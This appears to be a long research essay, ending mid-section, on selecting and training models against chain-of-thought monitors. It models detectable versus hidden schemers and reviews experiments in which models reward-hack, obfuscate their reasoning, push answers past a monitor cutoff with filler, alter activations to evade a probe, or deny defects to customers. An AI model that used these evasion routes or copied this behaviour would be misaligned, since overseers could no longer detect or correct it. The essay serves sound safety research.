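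Training might also favour aligned models over undetectable schemers, because lessons learned from the flagged cases carry over to the rest. Let $R$ be the factor by which training multiplies the ratio of aligned models to undetectable schemers, so that $A'/S' = R \times A/S$. No detectable schemers remain after training, which means that $A' + S' = 1$, and so

$$S' = \frac{S}{S + RA}$$

For $S'$ to be no larger than $S$, the denominator has to be at least 1. Since $1 = A + W + S$, this requires $RA \ge A + W$, or

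$$R \ge 1 + \frac{W}{A}$$

In the post's example, a developer runs a monitor on several release candidates and finds that 60% are detectable schemers. The developer is willing to assume that at most 10% are undetectable schemers, which leaves at least 30% aligned. If training removes only the detectable schemers, the share of undetectable ones rises from 10% to 25%. To keep it at 10%, training has to multiply the ratio of aligned models to undetectable schemers by $1 + 0.6/0.3 = 3$. According to the post, there is little evidence that training would generalise so well, and the developer decides against training.

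This condition is hard to meet. At the threshold, training has raised the probability of an aligned model from $A$ to $A + W$, an increase equal to the entire original probability of a detectable schemer. If some detectable schemers learn to hide, training has to make an equal number of the already hidden schemers aligned.

The threshold also rises with the number of detectable schemers. At $W = 0.1$ and $A = 0.8$, training only has to improve the ratio by an eighth. The threshold is higher when many separate candidates scheme because there are more chances for one of them to become an undetectable schemer, even though more examples of bad behaviour should give training more to learn from. If all the examples came from one checkpoint, their number would be less worrying.

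Neither side of the inequality is easy to measure. The monitor gives an estimate of $W$, but by definition it can't distinguish aligned models from undetectable schemers, so $A$ rests on an assumption. If 10% of all candidates were aligned and 30% were undetectable schemers, the same 40% would look clean, but the threshold would be 7 rather than 3. To estimate $R$, the post suggests building several monitors whose errors are unrelated, training against some and checking with the others. One commenter doubted that enough such monitors exist, and the post says that the framework replaces one "vibe-check" with another. The framework does at least identify what someone who wants to train on monitors would have to show.

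### Both calculations on the same numbers

The two posts seem to disagree. MacDermott recommends throwing away models that fail, but in the three-type model, removing detectable schemers makes undetectable ones more likely. A commenter on *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* noted that restarting training whenever the monitor finds scheming is probably the closest thing to a filter that removes detectable schemers and has no other effect. If the restarts are independent, the formula for $S'$ also applies to selection.

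Of MacDermott's 1,000 models, 100 are aligned, 810 are misaligned and fail the test, and 90 are misaligned and pass it. In the three-type model, these proportions are $A = 0.10$, $W = 0.81$ and $S = 0.09$.

| | Aligned | Misaligned, fails | Misaligned, passes | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, before the test | 10% | 81% | 9% | – |
| Resampling until a model passes | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.9 |
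| Training on an easily gamed test | 10% | 0% | 90% | 0.1 |
| Training that just meets the threshold | 91% | 0% | 9% | 9.1 |

Resampling raises the aligned share from 10% to 50%, as MacDermott found. It also raises the share of models that are misaligned but pass the test from 9% to 50%. ($R$ is 0.9 rather than 1 because the test wrongly rejects a tenth of the aligned models, an error the three-type model leaves out.) MacDermott's calculation covers the first column and the other post's covers the third, and both are correct.

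The posts differ on the effect of training. By default, the three-type model assumes that training against a monitor doesn't change the ratio of aligned models to undetectable schemers, so $R$ is 1 and training is no worse than selection. In MacDermott's example of an easily gamed test, $R$ is 0.1 because the 810 models that would have failed all learn to pass. Selection concentrates existing hidden misalignment, while training on the test can create more of it. In this example, the chance of ending up with a misaligned model is 50% with selection and 90% with training.

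Much of the rise from 9% to 50% occurs because the developer keeps trying until it can release something. A developer who trains one model and releases it only if it passes has a 9% chance of releasing an aligned model, a 9% chance of releasing one with hidden misalignment, and an 82% chance of releasing nothing. Each further attempt raises the chances of both kinds of release.

If the developer will release a model either way, whether selection helps depends on how dangerous the detectable schemers would be in use. Suppose a detectable schemer does a fraction $d$ of the harm that an undetectable one does, because a monitor stops some of it. The expected harm is $0.81d + 0.09$ without the test and 0.5 with it, so selection reduces harm when $d$ is greater than about 0.51. The value of $d$ might be lower than that for a developer that runs a good monitor on everything its model does, and is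 probably higher for one that is about to give the model important work with little supervision.

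## What a low rate of flagged reasoning shows about a model

The flagged rate is the share of runs in which the monitor reports misbehaviour. A developer who keeps the candidate model with the lowest flagged rate may be selecting for good behaviour or for reasoning that discloses less, depending mostly on how the candidates differ.

### Misbehaviour and disclosure

A simple illustration separates the two. Ignore false alarms, so that the monitor flags only real misbehaviour. Let $m$ be the share of runs in which the model misbehaves and $d$ its disclosure rate. The flagged rate is then

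$$f = m \times d$$

Suppose a developer has three candidates:

| Run | Misbehaviour $m$ | Disclosure $d$ | Flagged $f$ | Hidden misbehaviour $m(1-d)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 90% | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| B | 4% | 40% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| C | 1.5% | 90% | 1.35% | 0.15% |

Choosing the model with the lowest flagged rate selects C, which is the right choice. Without C, the same rule would select B, which misbehaves exactly as often as A and hides six times as much of its misbehavior. Someone who saw only the second-to-last column would be about equally pleased with either choice.

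On its own, $f$ gives a lower bound on misbehaviour. Disclosure can't exceed 100%, so A must misbehave in at least 3.6% of its runs. C certainly misbehaves less than A if its own rate is below 3.6%. Since $m = f/d$, that holds whenever C discloses more than $1.35/3.6$, or 37.5%, of its misbehaviour. For B the threshold is 44%, slightly above the 40% it discloses. The developer therefore doesn't need to measure disclosure precisely. A rough test showing that C discloses at least half of its misbehaviour would be enough to prefer it to A, though any such test needs some way to catch misbehaviour without reading the reasoning.

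### What varies among the candidates

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, $\ln f = \ln m + \ln d$. Suppose that across the pool of candidates $\ln m$ and $\ln d$ are independent and normally distributed. When a sum of two such quantities comes out low, each accounts on average for a part of the shortfall in proportion to its variance. The share of the improvement in $\ln f$ that comes from lower disclosure is therefore

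$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\ln d)}{\mathrm{Var}(\ln m) + \mathrm{Var}(\ln d)}$$

If the standard deviations are 0.6 for $\ln m$ and 0.2 for $\ln d$, the share is $0.04/0.40$, or 10%. Swap them and it is 90%. (A standard deviation of 0.6 means that candidates commonly differ from the middle of the pool by a factor of about 1.8, and 0.2 means a factor of about 1.2.)

Now let the typical candidate misbehave in 4% of runs and disclose 30% of that, and let the developer keep the lowest flagged rate out of 16. On average the lowest of 16 normal values lies 1.77 standard deviations below the middle, which gives these typical results:

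| | Misbehaviour | Disclosure | Flagged | Hidden misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical candidate | 4% | 30% | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| Pick, if misbehaviour varies more | 1.5% | 27% | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| Pick, if disclosure varies more | 3.6% | 11% | 0.4% | 3.2% |

The flagged rate falls by two thirds in both pools. In one, the developer has got rid of most of the misbehaviour, but in the other, the chosen model has more hidden misbehaviour than the typical rejected candidate.

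Assuming independence is optimistic. If a model happens to find exploits during training and doesn't mention them, nobody closes those loopholes, so it might well hack more and disclose less. If the correlation between $\ln m$ and $\ln d$ is −0.5 in the pool where disclosure varies more, the share due to disclosure is 107%. The selected model then misbehaves slightly more often than the typical candidate, and looks better only because it discloses less.

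A company needs evidence other than the flagged rates to tell whether its candidate models differ mainly in misbehaviour or in how much they disclose. Candidates trained by quite different methods presumably vary a good deal in misbehaviour, but their disclosure can also vary for innocent reasons. Guan and colleagues found that monitorability generally improves as chains of thought get longer, so candidates that reason at different lengths probably disclose different amounts.

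### How much a single choice can do

A developer who uses the monitor only to choose among $N$ candidates passes on at most $\log_2 N$ bits of its information to the released model, because the choice has only $N$ possible outcomes. With 16 candidates, that is 4 bits. R1-Zero's training scored more than five million responses, so the ceiling would be above five million bits even if each score were a plain pass or fail. Four bits are far too few to build an elaborate habit of concealment, but the developer could still select a candidate that already has one.

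How far can they move disclosure, then? Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, studied an analyst who looks at many noisy estimates and reports the most striking one. They proved that the reported estimate overshoots the truth, on average, by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2I}$$

where $\sigma$ measures the spread of the noise and $I$ is the information about the noise that went into the choice. The formula counts information in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. Picking the largest of 16 equally noisy estimates uses $\ln 16$, or 2.77 nats, so the overshoot can't average more than $2.35\sigma$. An analyst who picks at random from the top four uses only half as much information, and the limit drops to $1.67\sigma$.

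The same kind of limit applies to real differences between candidates. Best-of-$n$ sampling is a technique in which a language model writes $n$ answers and a scorer keeps the best one. According to Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, the distribution of kept answers differs from the original distribution by at most

$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

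nats of Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For $n = 16$ this is 1.83 nats, or 2.6 bits. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that a divergence of $K$ nats can shift the average of a normally distributed quantity by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. If the quantity is $\ln d$ and the developer keeps the best of 16, the most that selection can lower it is 1.92 standard deviations.

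The standard deviation of $\ln d$ matters far more here than the number of bits. Choosing among 16 candidates carries the same few bits whether their disclosure rates are similar or very different. With a standard deviation of 0.02, that choice can cut the typical disclosure rate by at most 4%. With a standard deviation of 0.6, it can cut the rate by up to 68%. A small number of bits is therefore reassuring only when the candidates disclose at similar rates.

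### Repeated rounds

Researchers rarely choose just once, and the information they gain adds up over repeated rounds. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) analyzes how this affects a reused holdout set, which is data kept out of training for testing. Suppose that everything the analyst has learned from the holdout set so far fits into $k$ bits. The analyst could then have learned at most $2^k$ different things, each leading to a different next step. If each of those steps, fixed in advance, would give a misleading result with probability $\beta$, the step actually taken gives a misleading result with probability at most $2^k\beta$.

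If a check would mislead once in 1,000 times on fresh data, one choice among 16 options raises the upper bound on that rate to 16 in 1,000. A second round raises it to 256 in 1,000, and a third pushes it above a probability of 1, where it guarantees nothing. These are worst-case bounds, not forecasts, but they show how quickly a few bits per round can undo a formal safeguard.

Researchers can spend the bits more slowly by looking at less. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had AI agents develop machine-learning models and told them only whether each new model beat the best so far. In a run of 50 submissions with at most seven improvements, the first submission always counts as an improvement, which leaves

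$$\binom{49}{6} \approx 14 \text{ million}$$

possible sequences of answers, or about 24 bits. With 5,000 validation examples, the guaranteed margin of error grows from 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh. The agents did as well with these one-bit answers as with full scores, or better. Engineers who read flagged transcripts and patch what they find are at the other extreme. They take in far more than a bit per test, and they can act on the details.

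The effects of selection also compound if each round starts from the previous round's winner. If the example continues for three rounds of 16 candidates, with fresh variation of the same size each time, both pools end with a flagged rate of about 0.04%. The final model misbehaves in 0.2% of its runs in the pool where misbehaviour varies more, but in 2.9% in the pool where disclosure varies more, and it discloses the misbehaviour in under 2% of those runs. A company might also move from the first situation to the second. Once its engineers have made the easy fixes, later candidates may differ less in how much they misbehave, so more of each further drop in the flagged rate would come from reduced disclosure.

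In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated many generations of this kind of selection. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", each with a true value and a separate score on an alignment test. Models with better scores leave more copies in the next generation. Eicher counts a belief as deceptive if it scores well but has negative value. In the simplest version, raising the correlation between score and value from 0 to 1 cut the final share of deceptive beliefs from 35% to zero. Harsher selection mostly changed how fast the population settled, and the final share stayed between 19% and 21%.

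In a later version, Eicher drew a tenth of the beliefs from a deceptive cluster, and about 32% of the final population's beliefs were deceptive. Some of that rise may come from how deceptive beliefs were counted, because the "neutral" cluster sits close to zero value and some of its members would meet the definition from the start. The simulation contains no language models, but its results are consistent with the arithmetic above, in which the quality of the test matters more than how strongly one selects on it.

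### What happened to reused test sets

Machine-learning researchers have chosen models by their test scores for decades, and MacDermott cites this experience to argue that validation is much safer than training. In theory, reusing a test set should make its scores much less reliable. If researchers submit $t$ models all at once to a test set of $N$ examples, the worst error in their scores grows only as $\sqrt{\log t / N}$. If they design each model after seeing the earlier scores, the worst error can grow as $\sqrt{t/N}$, so a test set of 10,000 examples could in principle be useless after about 10,000 models.

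Dwork and colleagues demonstrated this by giving an imaginary analyst 10,000 random attributes and randomly chosen labels, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst kept attributes that seemed to predict the label in both the training data and the holdout data, then combined 500 of them into a classifier that scored over 63% on the holdout data. To do this, the analyst had to consult the holdout data about all 10,000 attributes, which gave far more information than a choice among 16 models would.

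Real benchmarks have held up much better. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had competed on for almost ten years. They used the same sources and followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3–15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11–14 on ImageNet, which looks at first like the result of overfitting to the original test sets.

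The newest models didn't lose the most accuracy, as we would expect if researchers had been tuning their models to the old images. AlexNet, an early neural network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% on ImageNet, while the best model fell slightly less, from 82.9% to 72.2%. The ranking barely changed, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one (1.7 on CIFAR-10). Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. When they built another ImageNet test set from the images that human labellers agreed on most, accuracy rose by 2 points. They couldn't rule out a loss from reusing the old test that was the same for every model.

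Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, allows a cleaner comparison. It splits each test set in two at random, shows competitors their scores on the public half during the contest, and uses the private half only once, for the final ranking. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two scores in 120 competitions, one of which received more than 35,000 submissions. Where overfitting appeared, it typically lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The exceptions mostly had flawed splits or tiny test sets. One public test set had 90 examples, and another competition's data came from seven people. Based on the competitions scored by accuracy, they suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set.

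Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, offer an explanation based on description length. They imagine an expert who fell asleep on the day the test set was made, and ask how long a description this expert would need to rebuild a later model. For ResNet-152, a well-known image classifier, they estimate between 426 and 1,032 bits, depending on how they count. With 50,000 test images, a model with such a short description can't have overfitted very badly. Its measured error was 4.5%, and their upper bounds on its true error range from 7.4% to 9.5%. Bertran and colleagues found much the same with AI agents, where a fresh agent could largely reproduce the winning model from a 32-token summary.

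Later work also shows the limits of this reassurance. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) looked at automated searches for good training settings and found such overfitting to the validation data in about 40% of them. Intent also matters. When Bertran and colleagues let their agents see the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the validation result was over 10% better than the result on untouched data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

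Luck inflates winning scores on public rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models that let some companies test several versions privately and publish only one score. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, and in real submissions a company could get a higher score even when the versions were identical. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls this the winner's curse. It would also affect flagged rates. If 16 identical models each have a true flagged rate of 1.6% and the developer tests each on 1,000 runs, the lowest measured rate will be about 0.9%. Testing the winner again on new runs would correct the error.

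### Blind spots don't average out

That remedy works because the error comes from chance. In the first example, a developer with 1,000 runs per candidate would see B beat C about a third of the time, and with around 19,000 runs the gap would be clear. But even after a million runs, B's flagged rate would be less than half of A's, although the two misbehave equally often. The monitor misses 60% of B's misbehaviour because it doesn't appear in B's reasoning, and running more tests of the same kind won't change that.

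Image benchmarks don't have this problem to the same degree. A photograph of a cat shows a cat whichever network classifies it, so the label is an independent standard. But a monitored model writes the evidence that the monitor judges it by. If someone repeated the work of Recht and colleagues for a monitor, with newly written tasks and the same three candidates, the flagged rates would again be near 3.6%, 1.6% and 1.35%. The ranking would be the same, and B would still look far better than A.

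This may be why the Kaggle results look so much better than the single-benchmark searches by Chen and colleagues, whose gains rarely carried over to other benchmarks for the same fault. Kaggle's public and private halves are random samples of one set of examples, so entrants can overfit only to chance differences between them. Two benchmarks for the same fault measure different things, just as a monitor's flags measure something different from a model's actual misbehaviour.

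Research on reward models gives a closer parallel, because a reward model is also an imperfect stand-in for what people want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller proxy models on its preferences. It tested optimisation against these proxies by reinforcement learning and by best-of-$n$ sampling, which changes no weights. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell as optimisation increased. Relative to divergence from the starting model, both the rise and the fall were faster with best-of-$n$. Selection alone can therefore optimise a flawed measure past the point where doing so helps. However, a single pick among 16 samples, at under 2 nats of divergence, probably still helps if the measure is reasonably good.

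More data helps with those proxies. In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, the achievable improvement grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of human-style comparisons used to train the proxy. More data can also make a chain-of-thought monitor better at reading what a model has written, but not at finding the misbehaviour that B leaves out.

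## Controlled experiments on rewarding reasoning and rewarding outputs

Zhou and Tao (2026) write in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* that penalising a model for what a monitor finds in its chain of thought can suppress the visible evidence of misbehaviour faster than the misbehaviour itself. Other experiments apply less direct pressure, by grading only the model's output or leaving the monitor out of the reward.

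Guan and colleagues used direct pressure to check whether their monitorability tests would detect deliberate spoiling of a model's reasoning. They trained models about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini in a standard internal reinforcement learning set-up with a broad mix of tasks, and added a reward for obfuscation.

One run rewarded the model for any chain of thought that made its later actions hard to predict. Monitorability fell drastically across the test suite, mostly because the reasoning became much shorter. The length levelled off partway through training, but monitorability kept falling. Some chains of thought shrank to a single filler word, such as "Weasel".

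The other run penalised the model for writing about three topics that the tests look for, including reward hacking. Average monitorability did not fall. It dropped on only one of the 13 evaluations, a set of impossible coding tasks, and the drop was small. Guan and colleagues suspect that the three topics rarely came up in training, so the penalty rarely applied.

The narrow penalty is the better guide to indirect pressure, because engineers who patch what a monitor flags would presumably affect only the kinds of misbehaviour it flags. An average over many tests could hide the resulting decline. The tests easily detected the problem in a model whose reasoning had nearly vanished. But the experiment had two main runs and didn't systematically vary the penalty, so it can't show how small a decline the tests would detect.

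### How a penalty on outputs reaches the reasoning

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, by Jacob Drori, Luke Marks and colleagues, tests whether feedback on outputs spills over into reasoning. The researchers rewarded models for solving a task and subtracted a penalty if the output had an unwanted property, such as a mention of cheating. They then checked whether the same property disappeared from the reasoning.

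Adding the penalty to the update rule for outcome-based training separates two mechanisms. Let $T(a)$ be the task reward for an output $a$ and $P(a)$ the penalty. Leaving out the comparison with the group average, a response with chain of thought $c$ moves the weights in the direction

$$\big[T(a) - P(a)\big]\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c \mid q) \;+\; \big[T(a) - P(a)\big]\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid q, c)$$

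The penalty appears in both the left-hand term, for the reasoning, and the right-hand term, for the output.

Its presence in the left-hand term causes what the researchers call conditional spillover. Suppose every response solves the task and earns 1 point, and half of the chains of thought mention cheating. The output mentions cheating 80% of the time after a chain that mentions it, and 20% of the time after a chain that doesn't. If outputs that mention cheating lose 1 point, responses whose chains mention it average 0.2 points and the rest average 0.8. Training reinforces responses that score above the overall average of 0.5, so chains that don't mention cheating become more common even though the chains themselves are not graded.

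This pressure would disappear if the output were equally likely to mention cheating regardless of what the reasoning contained. Parametric spillover, the carry-over through shared weights, would remain because it comes from the right-hand term.

Each mechanism suggests a remedy. To stop parametric spillover, the researchers used separate models for the reasoning (the "mind") and the output (the "face"). To stop conditional spillover, they used reward targeting, which removes the penalty from the term for the reasoning. With both in place, the update becomes

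$$T(a)\,\nabla_{\theta_m} \log \pi_{\theta_m}(c \mid q) \;+\; \big[T(a) - P(a)\big]\,\nabla_{\theta_f} \log \pi_{\theta_f}(a \mid q, c)$$

where $\theta_m$ are the mind's weights and $\theta_f$ the face's. Neither remedy is complete alone. If the developer only splits the model, the mind still earns more when its reasoning leads the face to write clean-looking outputs. If the developer only targets the reward, the reasoning and the output still share weights.

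### Three settings and where the remedies failed

Drori and colleagues tried this in three settings with Qwen models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, and averaged their results over ten runs.

In the first experiment, a model had to solve a puzzle and submit its answer to a checking program. The researchers randomised the correct answer, so the model could only succeed reliably by reading it from the program's code. In some runs they penalised outputs that contained the word "verifier", their name for the program. In others, they penalised outputs that a language model judged to mention reading the code. Under both penalties the model still submitted the right answer nearly every time, but its reasoning mentioned reading the code less often. The two remedies together completely removed this spillover from outputs to reasoning, and the training reward stayed high.

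In the second setting, the model had to factor the derivative of a polynomial. Training penalized outputs that contained the fully expanded derivative, and the expansion then disappeared from the reasoning as well. Combining the remedies restored most of it at the same training reward. The disappearance is weaker evidence of concealment here because the prompt included worked examples of a method that doesn't need the expansion, so the model may have partly changed how it solved the problems.

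The remedies failed in the third setting. The model answered questions whose correct answers were random, but a hint in the prompt revealed the answer, for example by attributing it to the user's professor. Penalising outputs that mentioned the hint made the reasoning mention it much less, although the model still used it to answer. Each remedy alone kept the hint visible in the reasoning but lowered the training reward. With both, the monitor detected the hint about as often as it had without any penalty, but the reward fell almost to zero. Because the reward is the task score minus the penalty, it could have fallen because the model failed the questions or because it answered correctly but still mentioned the hint in its output. Either way, a developer who needed that reward would have a reason to drop the remedies.

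### Objections to the early results

The team first reported the effect in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)*, by lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues (2025). The experiment used a similar puzzle with a checking program, and the judge saw only the model's short explanation of each command, not the command itself. In many runs, the model read the program's code in the same turn as it wrote that it couldn't see the code.

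Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied with several objections. The cheat needed little or no reasoning, so the model had no need to write about it. The experiment used one task, so the model could learn very specific tricks for it. The output reward was about as close to grading the reasoning as an output reward can be. And because the researchers had sabotaged the task, the model could earn the task reward only by cheating.

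Shah also doubted that the numbers were alarming. With the penalty, the judge's average score for how much the chain of thought talked about reading the code fell from about 0.32 to 0.13, but the share of tasks the model solved also fell by 11 percentage points. One could conclude that rewards that cause obfuscation are uncompetitive, or that the penalty was reducing some of the bad behaviour. Shah asked how hard the team had worked to get the result, since it would be good news for monitoring if they had searched for a long time to find a setting that produced obfuscation.

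Luke Marks accepted the caveats but said that the effect had been easy to find. The two penalised phrases were the first the team had tried, and the judge's prompt had needed only a few changes. He had also run the judge experiment for 40,000 attempts instead of 10,000. The score for the reasoning fell further, to 0.05, and the model solved 87% of the tasks, compared with an average of 82.6% in the shorter runs. This single longer run suggests that stopping early caused at least part of the loss of performance.

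The later paper answers the objection about a single task, and Zhou and Tao cite further work in which obfuscation learned from output supervision carried over to other tasks. The objection about forced cheating still applies, because in the settings with the checking program and the hint, the model had no honest way to succeed. The penalty could not have made it honest without it losing the task reward. These experiments show that a penalty on outputs can hide misbehaviour, but not how often it would do so if honest work could also earn the task reward.

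In the same discussion, Tomek Korbak also suggested that a model that learns to avoid a single word may become less likely to write that word anywhere, which wouldn't work for subtler kinds of concealment. That explanation doesn't fully account for the result with the judge, but Korbak also expected spillover to shrink in larger models with more reasoning training. Experiments with Qwen models of up to 14 billion parameters can't show whether he is right. He proposed giving the reasoning and the output separate vocabularies, which should weaken the link between them.

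### When a reward on reasoning does no harm

A reward can depend on the reasoning without making it less informative. Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict* (2026), sort such rewards by their relation to the reward for the outcome:

- An aligned reward favours reasoning that also helps the model earn the outcome reward.
- An orthogonal reward concerns something that makes no difference to the outcome, such as the format of the text.
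- An in-conflict reward penalises reasoning that the model would otherwise use to earn the outcome reward.

The main danger comes from rewards on reasoning that conflict with the outcome reward. Zhou and Tao report that these in-conflict rewards can preserve unwanted behaviour while suppressing discussion of it. A penalty for planning a hack conflicts with the outcome reward if the hack raises the task score, but the same penalty may do little harm in a task with no loophole. The developer therefore has to know something about the task's flaws to classify the reward, but developers use a monitor because of flaws they do not know about.

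In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried rewards meant to make reasoning more informative. They built pairs of prompts that differed by one addition, such as a suggested answer, a relevant medical finding or an incentive to lie, then trained models to describe the addition's role in their reasoning. One of their three methods was reinforcement learning with a reward based partly on a language model's assessment of the chain of thought. All three methods generally improved monitorability on twelve separate tasks.

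The size of the improvement is harder to establish. A model may have given the suggested answer anyway, so a tester can't tell which answers the suggestion caused and can only put bounds on how many of those the monitor caught. On one task, one of the other two methods raised the score based on the upper bound by 12.45 points but lowered the score based on the lower bound by 6.22 points, so the monitor might have become better or worse at catching answers the suggestion caused.

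Training can also undo some of the damage from direct pressure. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) started with a small model that had learned to hack Python problems and hide it from a monitor. The model hacked 86.3% of the time, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the hacks. The researchers then trained the model with their mutual-information reward and a penalty for changes in the outputs that followed a given chain of thought. The hacking rate fell to 26.6%, and the monitor caught 37.4% of the remaining hacks, with false alarms on 3.9% of honest runs.

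The share of runs with hidden hacks, calculated by multiplying the rates, fell from about 85% to about 17%. This was mostly because hacking became less common, rather than because the reasoning disclosed hacks more often.

### Hidden misbehaviour without a penalty

Both kinds of experiment add a penalty or reward aimed at an unwanted property. In their earlier work on mutual information, Anwar and colleagues also trained models on the task reward alone, and the monitor became much less accurate in two of three environments.

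One was the mathematics task whose checker accepted any negative number. In the other, the model had to translate mathematical statements into Lean, a formal language, but was rewarded for anything the Lean compiler accepted, including empty statements unrelated to the original. The models learned to write reasoning that looked genuine, with some correct steps, and then give outputs that exploited the flaw. Adding a reward for satisfying the monitor made the problem worse in all three environments. The mathematics prompt contained hints encouraging the model to try negative answers, so the experiment shows what can happen after a model finds a loophole but doesn't measure how often models find one.

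Yan and Hewitt (2026) studied the same problem in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* by training matched pairs of models, one with a correct reward and the other with a faulty one. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but the faulty reward was given only for exceeding it. In another, the model judged two equally good answers, and the faulty reward was higher for favouring the one from Google's Gemini. In a coding task, the faulty reward was given only for programs that passed some tests and failed others.

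Models trained on faulty rewards misbehaved in 59–100% of cases, but the monitor flagged only 18% of the misbehavior on average. Models given a word limit would reason about staying within it and then write up to three times as much. A stronger monitor helped only when the reasoning contained evidence of the misbehavior, such as a draft of the faulty program.

The models may not be concealing their misbehaviour. The faulty reward favours a fixed habit, and a model can learn a habit of writing too much without reasoning about it. The monitor has the same problem either way. Yan and Hewitt had another model infer what the faulty reward favoured, and added that description to half of the training prompts. The monitor then caught 85% of the misbehaviour, while the average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 87% to 79%. The monitor also flagged more of the correctly trained models' reasoning,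 especially on the judging task.

Training a model on documents about a monitor can lead it to obfuscate its reasoning, even without reinforcement learning. Anwar and colleagues reproduced an experiment by Haskins and colleagues on a customer-support model. They first trained the model on documents about a fictional company's policy of hiding product defects, and it hid the defects while reasoning openly about doing so. They then trained it on documents about a monitor that detects such reasoning and leads to a shutdown. None of the documents demonstrated obfuscated reasoning, but the model stopped acknowledging the defects in its chain of thought and explicitly denied them to customers 75.7% of the time. The monitor's accuracy was 72.8%, compared with 97.8% for the original model.

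A test of indirect pressure needs a comparison group trained on the task reward alone. Without one, a researcher could blame a monitor or penalty for a decline that ordinary training would have caused anyway.

### Discarding flagged outputs

No published experiment seems to choose among whole models by their monitor results. The closest design discards individual outputs. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on coding problems where it could cheat by overwriting the function that runs the tests. They compared penalising flagged outputs with dropping them from training, which is called screening. They trained each version ten times and used the environment's own labels to tell whether the model had cheated.

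The model wrote no chain of thought, so the monitors read either its code or its internal activations. When the researchers penalised outputs flagged by the activation monitor, known as a probe, the model first used hacks that the probe already missed. Later it changed its internal representations so that the probe responded less. Screening prevented this change completely, but the model still learned the hacks that the probe had missed from the start. When the monitor was a language model, screening had no advantage.

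The probe result roughly fits MacDermott's distinction between validation and training. Screening concentrated the hidden misbehaviour that already existed, while the penalty trained the model to hide misbehaviour in new ways. But screening is not purely validation, because the outputs that pass still change the weights. In a run of 400 steps with 256 outputs per step, the monitor's decisions can influence training about 102,000 times.

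Wong and colleagues also found that a monitor's blind spots matter more than its overall error rate. They simulated monitors that gave the wrong verdict at random in 10% or 30% of cases. The simulated monitors suppressed cheating at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy, because random errors have no pattern for the model to exploit.

Checking the result with a different monitor may not help much. Over three runs, accuracy fell by 43% for the language model monitor used in training and by 30–34% for three others not used in training. A developer who trained or selected a model with one of these monitors and then checked it with another as a held-out signal would probably miss many of the same hacks.

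### What differs between runs

A few results from repeated runs suggest what selecting by monitor results would do. Zhou and Tao trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Python problems. The reward depended on one visible test, so the model could cheat by hard-coding the expected result. The researchers used hidden tests to detect this. One of their monitors cut off each chain of thought after a quarter of its length and had the model answer from there. If this answer matched the one the model gave after its full reasoning, the match counted as a sign of hard-coding and lowered the reward.

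Three runs that differed only in their random seed ended with hacking rates of 9%, 13% and 93%. The median monitor score was zero in all three, and the average was lowest in the run with 93% hacking, at 0.020, compared with 0.127 and 0.154 in the other two. A developer who selected the model with the lowest average score would have chosen the worst one. Models trained this way had learned to open with generic planning and filler, which pushed the hard-coded answer past the cutoff. Because the monitor was part of the reward, this shows the danger of choosing models by a signal already used in training.

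Yan and Hewitt kept the monitor out of training, so their runs are more like candidates that a developer could use a monitor to choose between. On the coding task, their smallest model hacked at nearly the same rate in all three runs, averaging 67% with a spread of 3 points. Its monitorability score averaged 0.27 with a spread of 0.27, because in some runs the reasoning collapsed to phrases such as "Output code". Choosing the run that the monitor flagged least would probably have selected one with collapsed reasoning, which hacked about as often as the others.

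This matches the case where disclosure varies more than misbehaviour across the pool of candidates, so selection mostly favours not disclosing it. But three runs are too few to estimate either spread well, and the hacking rate has little room to vary when hacking is always rewarded.

### The missing selection experiment

A proper test would start with many training runs of a small model, perhaps 64, with different random seeds and training settings. The model would train on coding tasks with various loopholes, and some honest solutions would have to earn full reward so that misbehaviour could vary. The reward would not depend on the monitor. Hidden tests would show whether each output cheated, without anyone reading the chain of thought.

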